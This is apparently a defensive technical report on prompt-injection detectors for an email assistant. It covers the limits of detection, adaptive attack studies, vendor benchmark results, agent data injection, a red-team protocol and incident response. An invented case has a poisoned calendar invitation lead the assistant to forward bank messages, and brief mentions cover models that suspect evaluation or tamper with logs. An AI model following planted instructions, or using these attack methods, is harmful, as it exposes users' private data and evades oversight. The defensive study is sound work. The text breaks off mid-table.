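A team can plant known injections in a test mailbox to check whether the detector still catches old attacks. But a real attacker can write a new injection and revise it after every failure, so the team can't tell from the detector's TPR on a test set how often that attacker will succeed.

### Why past accuracy sets no limit

A TPR is an average over the attacks in a test set. Suppose the assistant's detector catches 990 of 1,000 past attacks, a TPR of 99%. An attacker needs only one text like the 10 it missed. The classifier gives identical texts the same score, so an invitation that passes once will pass in every user's calendar. If all 10 of the next day's injections were copies of that invitation, the same detector would have a TPR of zero that day.

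The test-set average is a good forecast only if the detector later receives the same kinds of text in the same proportions. Harmless mail roughly meets this condition because the people who write it don't know or care about the detector, but attackers have good reason to change their texts to avoid being caught.

There is also a limit that no amount of training can remove. Let A(x) be the probability that a random attack is the text x, and H(x) the probability that a random harmless text is x. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

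d = ½ × sum over all texts of |A(x) − H(x)|

It is 0 when attacks and harmless texts have the same distribution, and 1 when no text could be both. A detector in effect picks a set S of texts to flag. Its TPR is the share of attacks in S, A(S), and its FPR is the share of harmless texts in S, H(S). The gap between them is largest if S contains exactly the texts that are likelier as attacks, where A(x) exceeds H(x). Both distributions add up to 1, so A's total excess on those texts equals H's total excess on the others. Each is half of the summed differences, which is d. For any detector, therefore:

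TPR − FPR = A(S) − H(S) ≤ d

TPR ≤ FPR + d

If the false positive rate is 1% and the distance between the two distributions is 0.1, the true positive rate is at most 11%. A larger model or a better threshold can't raise that limit while the distributions stay the same.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance, which must be at least TPR − FPR. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections at an FPR of 1%, so those attacks are at least 0.81 away from that benchmark's harmless outputs. Future attackers can try to reduce this distance by imitating the requests that people send in ordinary email. It may not shrink to zero, though, because the text still has to make the assistant act.

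The limit depends on what the detector receives. If it also receives the user's request, the distributions cover pairs of request and text, and the distance between them is at least as large as it is for the text alone. This is another reason to use the judge that checks the assistant's messages to new addresses.

### What repeated attempts do

If a detector catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is

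1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A detector that caught 99.9% of attacks would have the same 63% chance of missing at least one after about 1,000 attempts, so cutting the miss rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. If the application acts on half of the missed texts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 39% at a TPR of 99%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending a classifier the same invitation 100 times amounts to one attempt, because the score never changes. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Differences between targets have the opposite effect, because the easy targets are compromised early and later attempts go to the hard ones.

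The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of Anthropic's 2025 model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. Quoting only the single-attempt figure would therefore greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. Extrapolating from it would greatly overstate that risk, because independent attempts at 4.7% each would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

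### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest test of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which is listed in the USENIX Security 2026 programme. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences reword the prompt, three retrain the model, and four are detectors: ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor. The other two are DataSentinel and MELON.

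Nasr's team chose an attack to suit each defence. They attacked the detectors with an automated search, which they ran on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. A language model proposed candidate texts, and the attack program placed each one in a tool output and ran the agent. The attacker received the agent's output, the detector's verdict and its confidence score. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The search built each new round from the more promising candidates and made up to 800 attempts per combination.

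The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The static attack is a single fixed template from AgentDojo. The median covers only combinations in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
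| ProtectAI v2 | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The paper's text reports attack success rates above 90% against Prompt Guard, ProtectAI and Model Armor, although its detailed results give exactly 90% for two of them. PIGuard had the lowest rate, 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' small gains would persist at an acceptable false positive rate.

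With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of the combinations. A team that tested only the static template would have concluded that the agent was safe.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with full knowledge. DataSentinel failed in every case, although its developers had trained it against optimised attacks. The model attacking DataSentinel received the methods section of the detector's paper and improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well.

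Nasr's team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was present. Both people and the search attempted 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. As a group, people also needed fewer attempts. They had an advantage because hundreds of people could try each challenge, while the search ran only once. Three individuals tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

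The claim that people defeated every challenge appears to conflict with the detailed results, which show a 0.0% success rate for three defended challenges. Rounding could explain this only if fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded. These rates are also weak evidence of how much a defence helps. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it, and differences in who took part may explain why the rate was higher with the defence.

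Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences could be broken, without measuring how much effort an attacker would need. They therefore gave the attacker ample computing power and more feedback than most outsiders would get. For example, an attacker who sends a malicious calendar invitation doesn't see the detector's score, unless the detector is public and the attacker runs a copy. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the twelve results can't be used to rank them. The study left out agents that plan all their tool calls before reading untrusted text, because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail against them.

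Choudhary and colleagues reached similar conclusions about known-answer detection. Zhan, Fang and colleagues also reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks break defences for agents that read outside content. The public challenge LLMail-Inject collected attacks that people had adapted to a defended email assistant.

### Real injections, revised up to 64 times

Nasr's team started from a benchmark's goals, while Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, started from injections in their BrowseSafe++ collection, most of which came from real web pages. Their procedure, BrowseSafe-Adapt, first runs a browser agent on a page with the original injection. A program checks the agent's answer and the state of a sealed test environment to decide whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, one model diagnoses the failure and another revises the injection for the next attempt. The procedure stops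 at the first success or after 64 attempts.

They ran it on 1,024 tasks against seven agents. In the table, an answer goal requires changing only the agent's reply, while an action goal requires changing the environment, such as by sending a message.

| Agent's model | ASR, original injection | ASR, within 64 attempts | Answer goals | Action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
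| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections made Kimi K2 look nearly seven times as safe as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Against the revised injections, Kimi K2 was slightly more vulnerable than Gemini, so testing with static attacks gave even the order of the models incorrectly.

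Chen and colleagues then put their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the test on the same tasks. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections.

| Measure | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| ASR within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| ASR within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Action goals, within 64 attempts | 82.1% | 66.7% |
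| Mean attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector reduced first-attempt success by two-thirds, but reduced success within 64 attempts by only a tenth. Much of the difference is because the attacker learned from earlier attempts. Without the detector, the attacker succeeded on 79% of tasks within eight attempts, whereas eight independent attempts with a 4.0% chance each would have succeeded on about 28%. The detector still made the attacker use about 1.7 times as many attempts, and its protection against action goals was still noticeable after 64 attempts.

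Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 came on pages that the detector had passed. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks with action goals, the agent also finished the user's task. A user who receives the right answer therefore has no reason to suspect an attack, and a tester can't treat a completed task as evidence that the attack failed.

The attacker in this test could reset the environment and read a diagnosis after each failure, so the results overstate the risk to most mailboxes. The results also come from web pages, with only one agent paired with one detector. A better detector might slow the attacker's search more.

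### What model developers report

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Two VentureBeat articles give figures from Anthropic's cards with and without additional safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

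Results for browser agents improved quickly. According to VentureBeat, individual attempts against Opus 4.8 in May succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, released in July. These tests cover Anthropic's own products, so the rates may not apply to an assistant that uses the same model with different tools and without those safeguards.

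Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparisons between developers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and The Decoder adds the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
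| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

An outside firm designed the benchmark, but Anthropic chose to publish these results in its own card, where its models perform best. OpenAI's cards report different tests. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.5 card covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

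BrowseSafe-Adapt independently tested two of the models and found the same order but much higher rates, at 30.7% for Sonnet 5 and 65.2% for GPT-5.5. That test allowed 64 attempts instead of 15 and included many answer goals. The large gap suggests that none of these percentages is a property of the model alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour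 in real use harder to predict. The same doubt applies to injection tests if a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested.

The choice of model may matter more to the assistant's team than the choice of detector. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attack success rates within 15 attempts range from 2% to 44% across models, whereas adding a detector in Chen's test lowered the 64-attempt rate from 94% to 84%. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the team should also test a different model.

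### Attacks that contain no instruction

Most detectors look for text that tells the assistant to do something. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues describe attacks that plant a false fact instead. They call this agent data injection and classify it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

The calendar service fills in some fields of a calendar record, such as the organiser's address, while an outsider writes others, such as the description. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the organiser an agenda. An attacker who controls the description can make the model misread part of it as a genuine organiser field with a different address. The assistant then carries out the user's request but sends the agenda to the attacker.

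Choi's team define the difference in terms of what the model mistakes the attacker's text for. Let I be the legitimate instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. When an ordinary injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if A were part of the instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

When agent data injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if A were part of the trusted data:

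model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

Agent data injection works because a language model only estimates where one field of a record ends and the next begins, whereas an ordinary program follows strict rules. Across six models, the attack succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time on JSON records and 33.3 to 100% of the time on web page data. Defences built for agents limited ordinary injections to a success rate of 0.0 to 0.7%, but agent data injection succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time.

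Choi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on real browser and coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The Hacker News reports that the three companies confirmed the attack was valid, that the researchers knew of no fix, and that there were no public reports of its use outside research. The attacker needs to know the format in which the agent stores its data. The six models date from 2025, so newer ones may resist better.

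Detectors could learn to flag text that imitates a record's structure, but a false statement in plain prose may look no different from a true one. The assistant's judge may also miss the attack, because the user asked for a message to the organiser and the proposed tool call appears to send one. The application can avoid the problem by taking the organiser's address directly from the calendar service and comparing it with the address in the tool call, so the check doesn't rely on a model to identify the genuine address.

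More general protections had mixed results. According to The Hacker News, adding short random tags to field names reduced the attack's success rate from about 49% to 29% and kept the agents useful. A system that tracked where every piece of data came from stopped the attack completely, but the agents finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks.

### Is an imperfect filter worth having?

Willison has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in security. Programmers don't accept a database defence that stops 99% of SQL injections, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and reuse it. In a June post, Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. He accepted that training had made injections much harder to carry out, but still advised against deploying a system in which one could cause irreversible damage. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent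 failures would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt. But that bound covers only attackers like the ones who tried, and Willison is concerned about more sophisticated attackers.

Detectors can be useful against attackers who don't adapt. Although Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested, they still call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some crude attacks. An attacker who emails one fixed text to thousands of mailboxes and never checks the result has only one chance to get past the classifier those mailboxes share. If the classifier recognises the text, the whole campaign fails. Against such attackers, a detector's TPR on recent attacks is informative, and 99% would be excellent.

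Supporters also argue that detectors make attackers work harder. BrowseSafe-Guard increased the effort required by a factor of about 1.7, and in Nasr's test with Gemini 2.5 Pro the four detectors raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46. Whether this matters depends on how easily an attacker can keep trying. If an attacker can practise on a private account or a downloaded classifier, 46 attempts take little more effort than 13. But the victim may notice if each attempt means sending them another suspicious invitation.

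Repeated attempts can also reveal the attacker. Twenty alarms from one new sender would stand out if the team counted alarms by sender as well as by tool. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the attempts across many addresses, with some extra effort.

These arguments are compatible with Willison's because they concern different attackers and different amounts of harm. He is right when a determined attacker wants to trigger an action that nobody can undo. Once the bank's messages have gone to a stranger, it doesn't help that the detector stopped the previous 99 attempts. But his grade is too harsh for a crude campaign that would only spoil an answer. In that case, the relevant comparison is between the attacks the filter stops and the ordinary tasks it disrupts. In Chen's test, the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by almost seven percentage points.

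Those who would rely mainly on permission limits, as David C does, have a strong mathematical argument. A fixed limit doesn't depend on telling attack texts from harmless ones, so the total variation bound doesn't apply to it. Suppose the assistant may send mail to a new address only if the user typed that address in the request. Ordinary code can check this, and no wording in an invitation can change the result. If users had typed the address in 700 (an invented figure) of the day's 1,000 such tasks, the application would have to ask for confirmation in the other 300, or 1.5% of all tasks. Blocking flagged texts at an FPR of 1% would disrupt 4.9% of all tasks.

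The confirmation has to show the real address and the message content, taken from the tool call. Such prompts can be weak. The Hacker News reports that Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say what it would click, and that the coding agents explained their actions with reasoning based on the planted facts.

Limits on the agent also block some legitimate tasks and miss some attacks. An agent that fixes its plan before reading any mail can't do what a colleague's email asks, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such designs suit only some tasks. The rule about new addresses doesn't stop an attacker whom the user has written to before, or one who has taken over a colleague's account. The rule also doesn't protect the agent's answer, and a detector may not help much there. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, attackers achieved 91% of the goals that targeted the answer within 64 attempts.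 For a plain question about tomorrow's meetings, the application could show the calendar entries themselves beside the model's summary, so the user would see all three meetings.

The evidence favours relying mainly on permissions to prevent any action that would do serious harm. Schneier considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in the general case, though he notes that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. That progress makes successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't give the team a figure reliable enough to justify risking a user's bank messages. The detector is still worth running if it stops enough crude attacks to justify its false alarms.

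### A protocol for the assistant

To find out what its detector adds, the team has to attack the whole application. It needs a copy of the assistant with an invented but realistic mailbox, and 40 attacker goals (25 actions and 15 changes to the assistant's answer). The team tests every goal in four set-ups, with the detector on or off and the permission limits on or off, to measure separately what each protection contributes.

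**Attacker knowledge.** The testers receive the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the name of the classifier and both thresholds. Anyone can download the classifier, so keeping its name from the testers would make the detector look better than it is. A smaller run without this information can show how much secrecy helps, as Nasr's comparison did for MELON.

In the main test, the attacker sees the detector's score and everything the agent does. An outsider could get much of this information by opening an account and attacking their own mailbox. The team can repeat the test on ten of the goals, showing the attacker only what a stranger would see, which is whether the forwarded message arrived. The difference in results between the two tests estimates how much protection comes from the attacker's ignorance, which may not last.

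Each goal gets up to 200 automated attempts in each set-up, split into two separate searches because results vary a lot between searches. Most of Nasr's searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. With 40 goals and 4 set-ups, the maximum is 40 × 200 × 4 = 32,000 attempts, which would cost $1,600 at an invented price of 5 cents each, plus the cost of the attacking model. The team reports the ASR within 1, 10, 50 and 200 attempts, since a single percentage wouldn't show whether the detector stops attackers or only delays them.

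Three people who didn't build the defences spend two days on the goals that the automated search failed to reach with every protection on. They get the same information and feedback as the search, and a bonus for each new success. Averaging their results with the automated ones would be misleading, because a person's attempt takes far longer and may be worth many automated attempts.

**Scoring.** A program checks the test mailbox to see what the assistant sent, deleted or changed. For answer goals, it compares the reply with the correct list of meetings. A person then reads every apparent success, because Nasr's team found that automated attackers sometimes learned to score highly without achieving the goal. An attack that achieves its goal counts as a success even if the assistant also completes the user's task.

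**Stopping rule.** Work on a goal stops at the first success in that set-up or when the budget runs out. The test ends only when every goal has reached one of these points, even if early results look good. If the team changes a prompt or a threshold during the test, it restarts the count and includes some unused goals. It also repeats the test after a change of model, detector or tools.

Before the first attempt, the team should write down what it will do with the results. If any attacker gets the assistant to take an irreversible action even once with every protection on, the team removes the assistant's permission to take that action until a fixed rule can block it. For the other goals, the team keeps the detector if the drop in ASR within 10 attempts justifies the roughly 150 tasks a day that its two thresholds disrupt. If the attackers achieve none of the 40 goals, the rule of three puts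 the upper bound on the true success rate at 7.5%, and that bound applies only to attackers no better than the ones the team hired.

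## Handling an incident inside the organisation

No test can show that every injection will fail, so the assistant's team also needs a procedure for handling those that succeed. A detector alarm will rarely trigger this procedure, because nearly all alarms are false and the rest are for injections the detector caught. The team learns of a missed injection when a user finds a strange message in the sent folder, a researcher or vendor reports it, or someone reviews the assistant's activity.

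If a flag has blocked messages to new addresses and the model then tries to send one, it may be following the flagged text, which justifies opening a case automatically. About 49 harmless tasks a day would also meet this condition, few enough for a person to compare each blocked message with the user's request.

### Attempts, near misses and incidents

An attempt is an injection that reaches the application but has no effect, because the detector removes it or the model does not follow it. In a near miss, the model starts to follow the injection, for instance by writing the tool call that would forward the bank's messages, but another control stops the call. In an incident, the injection takes effect.

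Other organisations make these distinctions differently. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) notes that no definition of an AI incident is widely accepted. It quotes the OECD's definition, which requires harm, but its own definition also covers outcomes that only raise the risk of harm. One of its examples of an incident is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email extract a user's data without a click. This report classes EchoLeak as a flaw because, according to the guide, no customers were compromised and Microsoft fixed the problem.

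The team should record near misses separately from attempts that the detector blocked. A blocked attempt shows that the detector works, but in a near miss the detector and the model both failed, and one remaining control prevented the harm.

For setting priorities, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends looking at severity, the number of systems and people affected, the effect on customers and any regulatory consequences. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. The assistant's team could use a scale like this one:

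| Level | What happened | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The injection had no effect | The detector removes the invitation | Count it and keep a copy |
| Near miss | The model followed the injection, but another control stopped it | The application blocks a message to a new address | Investigate within one working day |
| Low incident | The answer was wrong, and the user can still correct it | The assistant leaves out a meeting | Investigate the same day |
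| High incident | Data left the mailbox, or the assistant did something it can't undo | A stranger receives one user's bank messages | Respond at once |
| Critical incident | The attack harmed several users or is still running | The same invitation works in five mailboxes | Respond at once and restrict the tool for everyone |

Until the evidence has been gathered, a case should get the highest level that remains plausible. The level also depends on the consequences for the user, since the missing meeting might be a court hearing. The detector's score should not affect the level, because an injection the detector missed has a low score however much damage it does.

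### What the logs must already contain

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that ordinary response plans assume the evidence will be in places such as system logs and disk images. An injection may leave nothing unusual there, because the assistant sends the bank's messages through an approved tool with the user's own permissions. The main evidence is a sentence that the model read during the task.

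*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what an organisation needs to record about a compromised agent, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. The table applies the relevant parts of the list to the assistant.

| What to record | In the assistant | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Everything the user and the assistant wrote | Whether the user asked for the action |
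| Reasoning | The text the model produced before each tool call | How the model interpreted the invitation |
| Data provenance | The sender, arrival time and exact text of each item | Where the instruction came from |
| Reads and writes, including memory | The emails it opened and any notes it saved for later sessions | What the attacker could have obtained, and whether the attack persists |
| Tools available and tools used | Each call with its arguments and the response | What the assistant did |
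| Identities and delegation | On whose behalf, and with which permissions, each call ran | Whether an access control failed |
| Autonomy, by design and in practice | Which actions need confirmation, and whether the user gave it | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |
| Trust boundaries | Which fields an outsider can write | Whether the application trusted outside text |

Pustozerova and colleagues also list the credentials that the agent used. Storing these in full would make the log a target for attackers, so the team should record only an identifier for each one. The rest of the list covers actions on the operating system and communication among several agents, neither of which applies to the assistant. The list reflects expert judgement, and they leave open which entries should be mandatory.

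The list has no separate entry for the model's version or the detector's verdict. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the model's name and version, along with timestamps and a session identifier that links events across services. OWASP's *Input threats* adds any detection signals that a text triggered. For the assistant, these signals should include the detector's version, its score for every text and the number of tokens it processed. An investigator can then tell whether the detector misjudged an attack or stopped after 512 tokens, before reaching the attack.

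The team should save each text exactly as the model received it. A link to the calendar event isn't enough, since the sender could change or cancel the invitation after the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated text may exist only briefly in the model's context, and recommend storing the full context in a tamper-proof format. They add that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. The application's ordinary code should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't access.

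The model's written reasoning is useful, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that it doesn't always match the process behind the model's actions. A team that uses a vendor's model also may not receive the full reasoning. The recorded tool calls are stronger evidence, at least of what happened.

### Privacy and storage

Storage is a minor problem for an assistant that handles only text. If each task involves 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes, the day's 20,000 tasks add 0.8 gigabytes to the log, or about 144 gigabytes over six months. Saving the whole context for each of a task's six model calls would multiply this by roughly 3.5, so the application should save each text once and record the order in which the model received the texts.

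Protecting privacy is much harder. A complete log duplicates people's mail, including messages from correspondents who don't know about the assistant. Under data protection law, organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied the trade-off between complete logging and privacy in depth.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when a case needs investigation. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements that the vendor will store nothing, so the application's own log is the only record. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months for the systems covered by its logging rules, but Pustozerova and colleagues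 note that even this may be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually.

The assistant's team could keep full texts for 30 days. For the next five months it would keep only times, tool names, detector scores and a keyed hash of each tool output. A keyed hash is a short code that the application computes from a text and a secret key. Identical texts produce identical codes, so the team could still find exact copies of an old attack, but not reworded ones. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a scenario in which attackers have exploited an assistant for three weeks before anyone notices. Keeping full texts for 30 days would cover those three weeks, with only nine days to spare.

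Cloud providers offer tools that mask personal data in logs, such as the one in AWS CloudWatch. Replacing every address with the same placeholder would hide where the bank's messages went. Giving each address its own consistent code lets an investigator see that six users' assistants wrote to the same recipient without learning who it is. Revealing the real address or opening the full texts should require a second person's approval.

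### What the published guidance adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the third revision of SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, in 2025. The guide organises incident response into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Coalition for Secure AI adds AI-specific entries to each function, such as removing unsafe memories under "recover". The NIST guide helps a team assign duties, but the coalition's entries are closer to what an engineer needs during an injection.

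Security teams usually search for known malicious files and network addresses, which they call indicators of compromise. The main addition in OWASP's guide is to treat the wording of prompts as another such indicator, so teams can search every other mailbox for the sentence in the invitation.

The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most detailed instructions. It recommends making forensic copies before containment, which varies by type of application. Containment means disabling tools and tightening authorisation for an agent, and resetting the memory and isolating sessions for an application with memory.

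The coalition also publishes a prompt-injection playbook that software can execute. The playbook suspends the session if the injection came from the user, filters or re-scores the document if it came from a retrieved document, and takes the agent offline if it was in the agent's configuration. But the playbook begins with a scan for known attack templates and ends if the scan finds nothing, so a missed injection never reaches the later steps. The branch for retrieved documents also doesn't check whether the agent has already acted, and leaves this to the analysts it alerts.

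Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that changes only an AI tool's answer. A finance analyst opens a link to a news article and asks the tool to summarise it. The part of the link after the # sign contains an instruction to make the summary highly negative. The tool includes the whole link in its prompt and produces a biased summary. No data leaves the company and no tool call looks suspicious, so an investigator needs the complete prompt to find the cause. Microsoft's five-step playbook for such cases relies heavily on its own products. Its separate guidance on Sentinel, its monitoring service, adds a containment step that can be used with any agent, which is to revoke the credentials the agent uses.

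### From the first signal to closure

The assistant's team can combine this guidance into one procedure:

1. **Open a case.** Record who reported the problem and when, and keep the original report.
2. **Stop further harm.** Turn off the affected tool for that user. Delete nothing.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the session's log, the suspected text, the agent's memory and the current settings, and suspend the deletion schedule for them.
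4. **Establish what happened.** Check whether the injection took effect, and assign a severity level.
5. **Contain the attack.** Block the text for all users, revoke credentials if necessary, and restrict the tool more widely if others are at risk.
6. **Find other affected sessions.** Search for the text and for its effects.
7. **Repair the application.** Fix the cause, and replay the attack against the repaired version.
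8. **Restore and review.** Turn the tool back on in stages, add the case to the tests, and close it once every remaining task has an owner and a deadline.

The second step, switching off the tool, comes before the copying because waiting for a full copy while the assistant is still forwarding mail could make the damage worse. This order appears to contradict the coalition's advice, but that advice is meant to keep containment from destroying evidence, and switching off a tool destroys none. Resetting the memory or removing the invitation does destroy evidence, so those steps have to wait until the copying is done.

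The team also needs to decide in advance who may switch off a tool. In the coalition's example, an engineer takes the model offline and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. One engineer works on the assistant's detector for one day a week, so the general on-call staff need a switch they can use without understanding the model.

Investigators may want a language model to help them read the logs, but the coalition warns that such tools can also become targets. A log of this attack contains the attacker's instructions, so a model that summarises the log will receive them as input. The model should therefore have no tools and no access to other mail.

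### System, contextual and cognitive causes

Aviation investigators trace an accident to several causes at different levels that combined to produce it. Ezell and colleagues adapt this method to agent incidents and sort their causes into three groups.

System causes are part of the agent in every session and include the training data, feedback, learning methods, the developer's instructions and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual causes are specific to the situation, such as an unclear request, a tool with excessive access or a planted instruction. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. The agent may overlook something (observation), misinterpret it (understanding), choose the wrong course (decision-making) or carry out the right one badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour,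 without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

They also match each group of causes to the records that can be used to test for it. Scaffolding logs and records of changes to the system help to identify system causes. User requests, outside content and information about tools are relevant to contextual causes. The model's reasoning and actions can provide evidence about all three groups.

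An analysis of EchoLeak shows how little an outsider can determine without the organisation's internal records. The public account established that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the email and that an attacker could place text in the mailbox. It couldn't show whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts to find out.

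A team can test some of the framework's hypotheses by replaying the session. The team gives the model the recorded context in an isolated environment, where simulated tools accept calls but send nothing. It then removes the suspected sentence and runs the session again. Because the model's output varies, the team needs to run both versions many times.

### A poisoned invitation that the detector missed

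In this invented case, the team already uses the two thresholds from the earlier plan. The assistant can write to a new address only if the user typed that address or confirms the message. An attacker has taken over the email account of a supplier the user wrote to in March.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 16:42 | The supplier's account sends an invitation for Wednesday. A polite note in its description asks for copies of the latest messages from the bank. |
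| Tuesday, 08:14 | The user asks, "What meetings do I have tomorrow?" The calendar returns three events. The detector gives the supplier's event a score of 0.04, and the application passes it to the model. |
| Tuesday, 08:14 | The model searches for the bank's messages and sends three of them to the supplier's address. The assistant then correctly lists three meetings. |
| Wednesday, 09:30 | The user notices the message in the sent folder and complains. |
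| Wednesday, 09:38 | The on-call engineer turns off sending for this user's assistant and copies the evidence. |
| Wednesday, 09:50 | The log confirms that the messages went out. The engineer declares a high incident and informs the legal staff, because reporting deadlines may already be running. |
| Wednesday, 09:55 | The team makes every user's assistant ask before sending anything, revokes the session's credentials and blocks the assistant from reading the invitation. |
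| Wednesday, 11:20 | A search finds the invitation in six other mailboxes. The assistant had read it in two of them and forwarded messages in one. The team raises the case to critical and contacts both affected users. |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The repaired version passes its tests, and the team begins to restore sending. |

The complaint alone didn't prove an injection. The user might have forgotten a request, somebody else might have logged in to the account, or the model might have made an ordinary mistake. The log entries narrow this down:

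| Question | Log entry | Finding |
|---|---|---|
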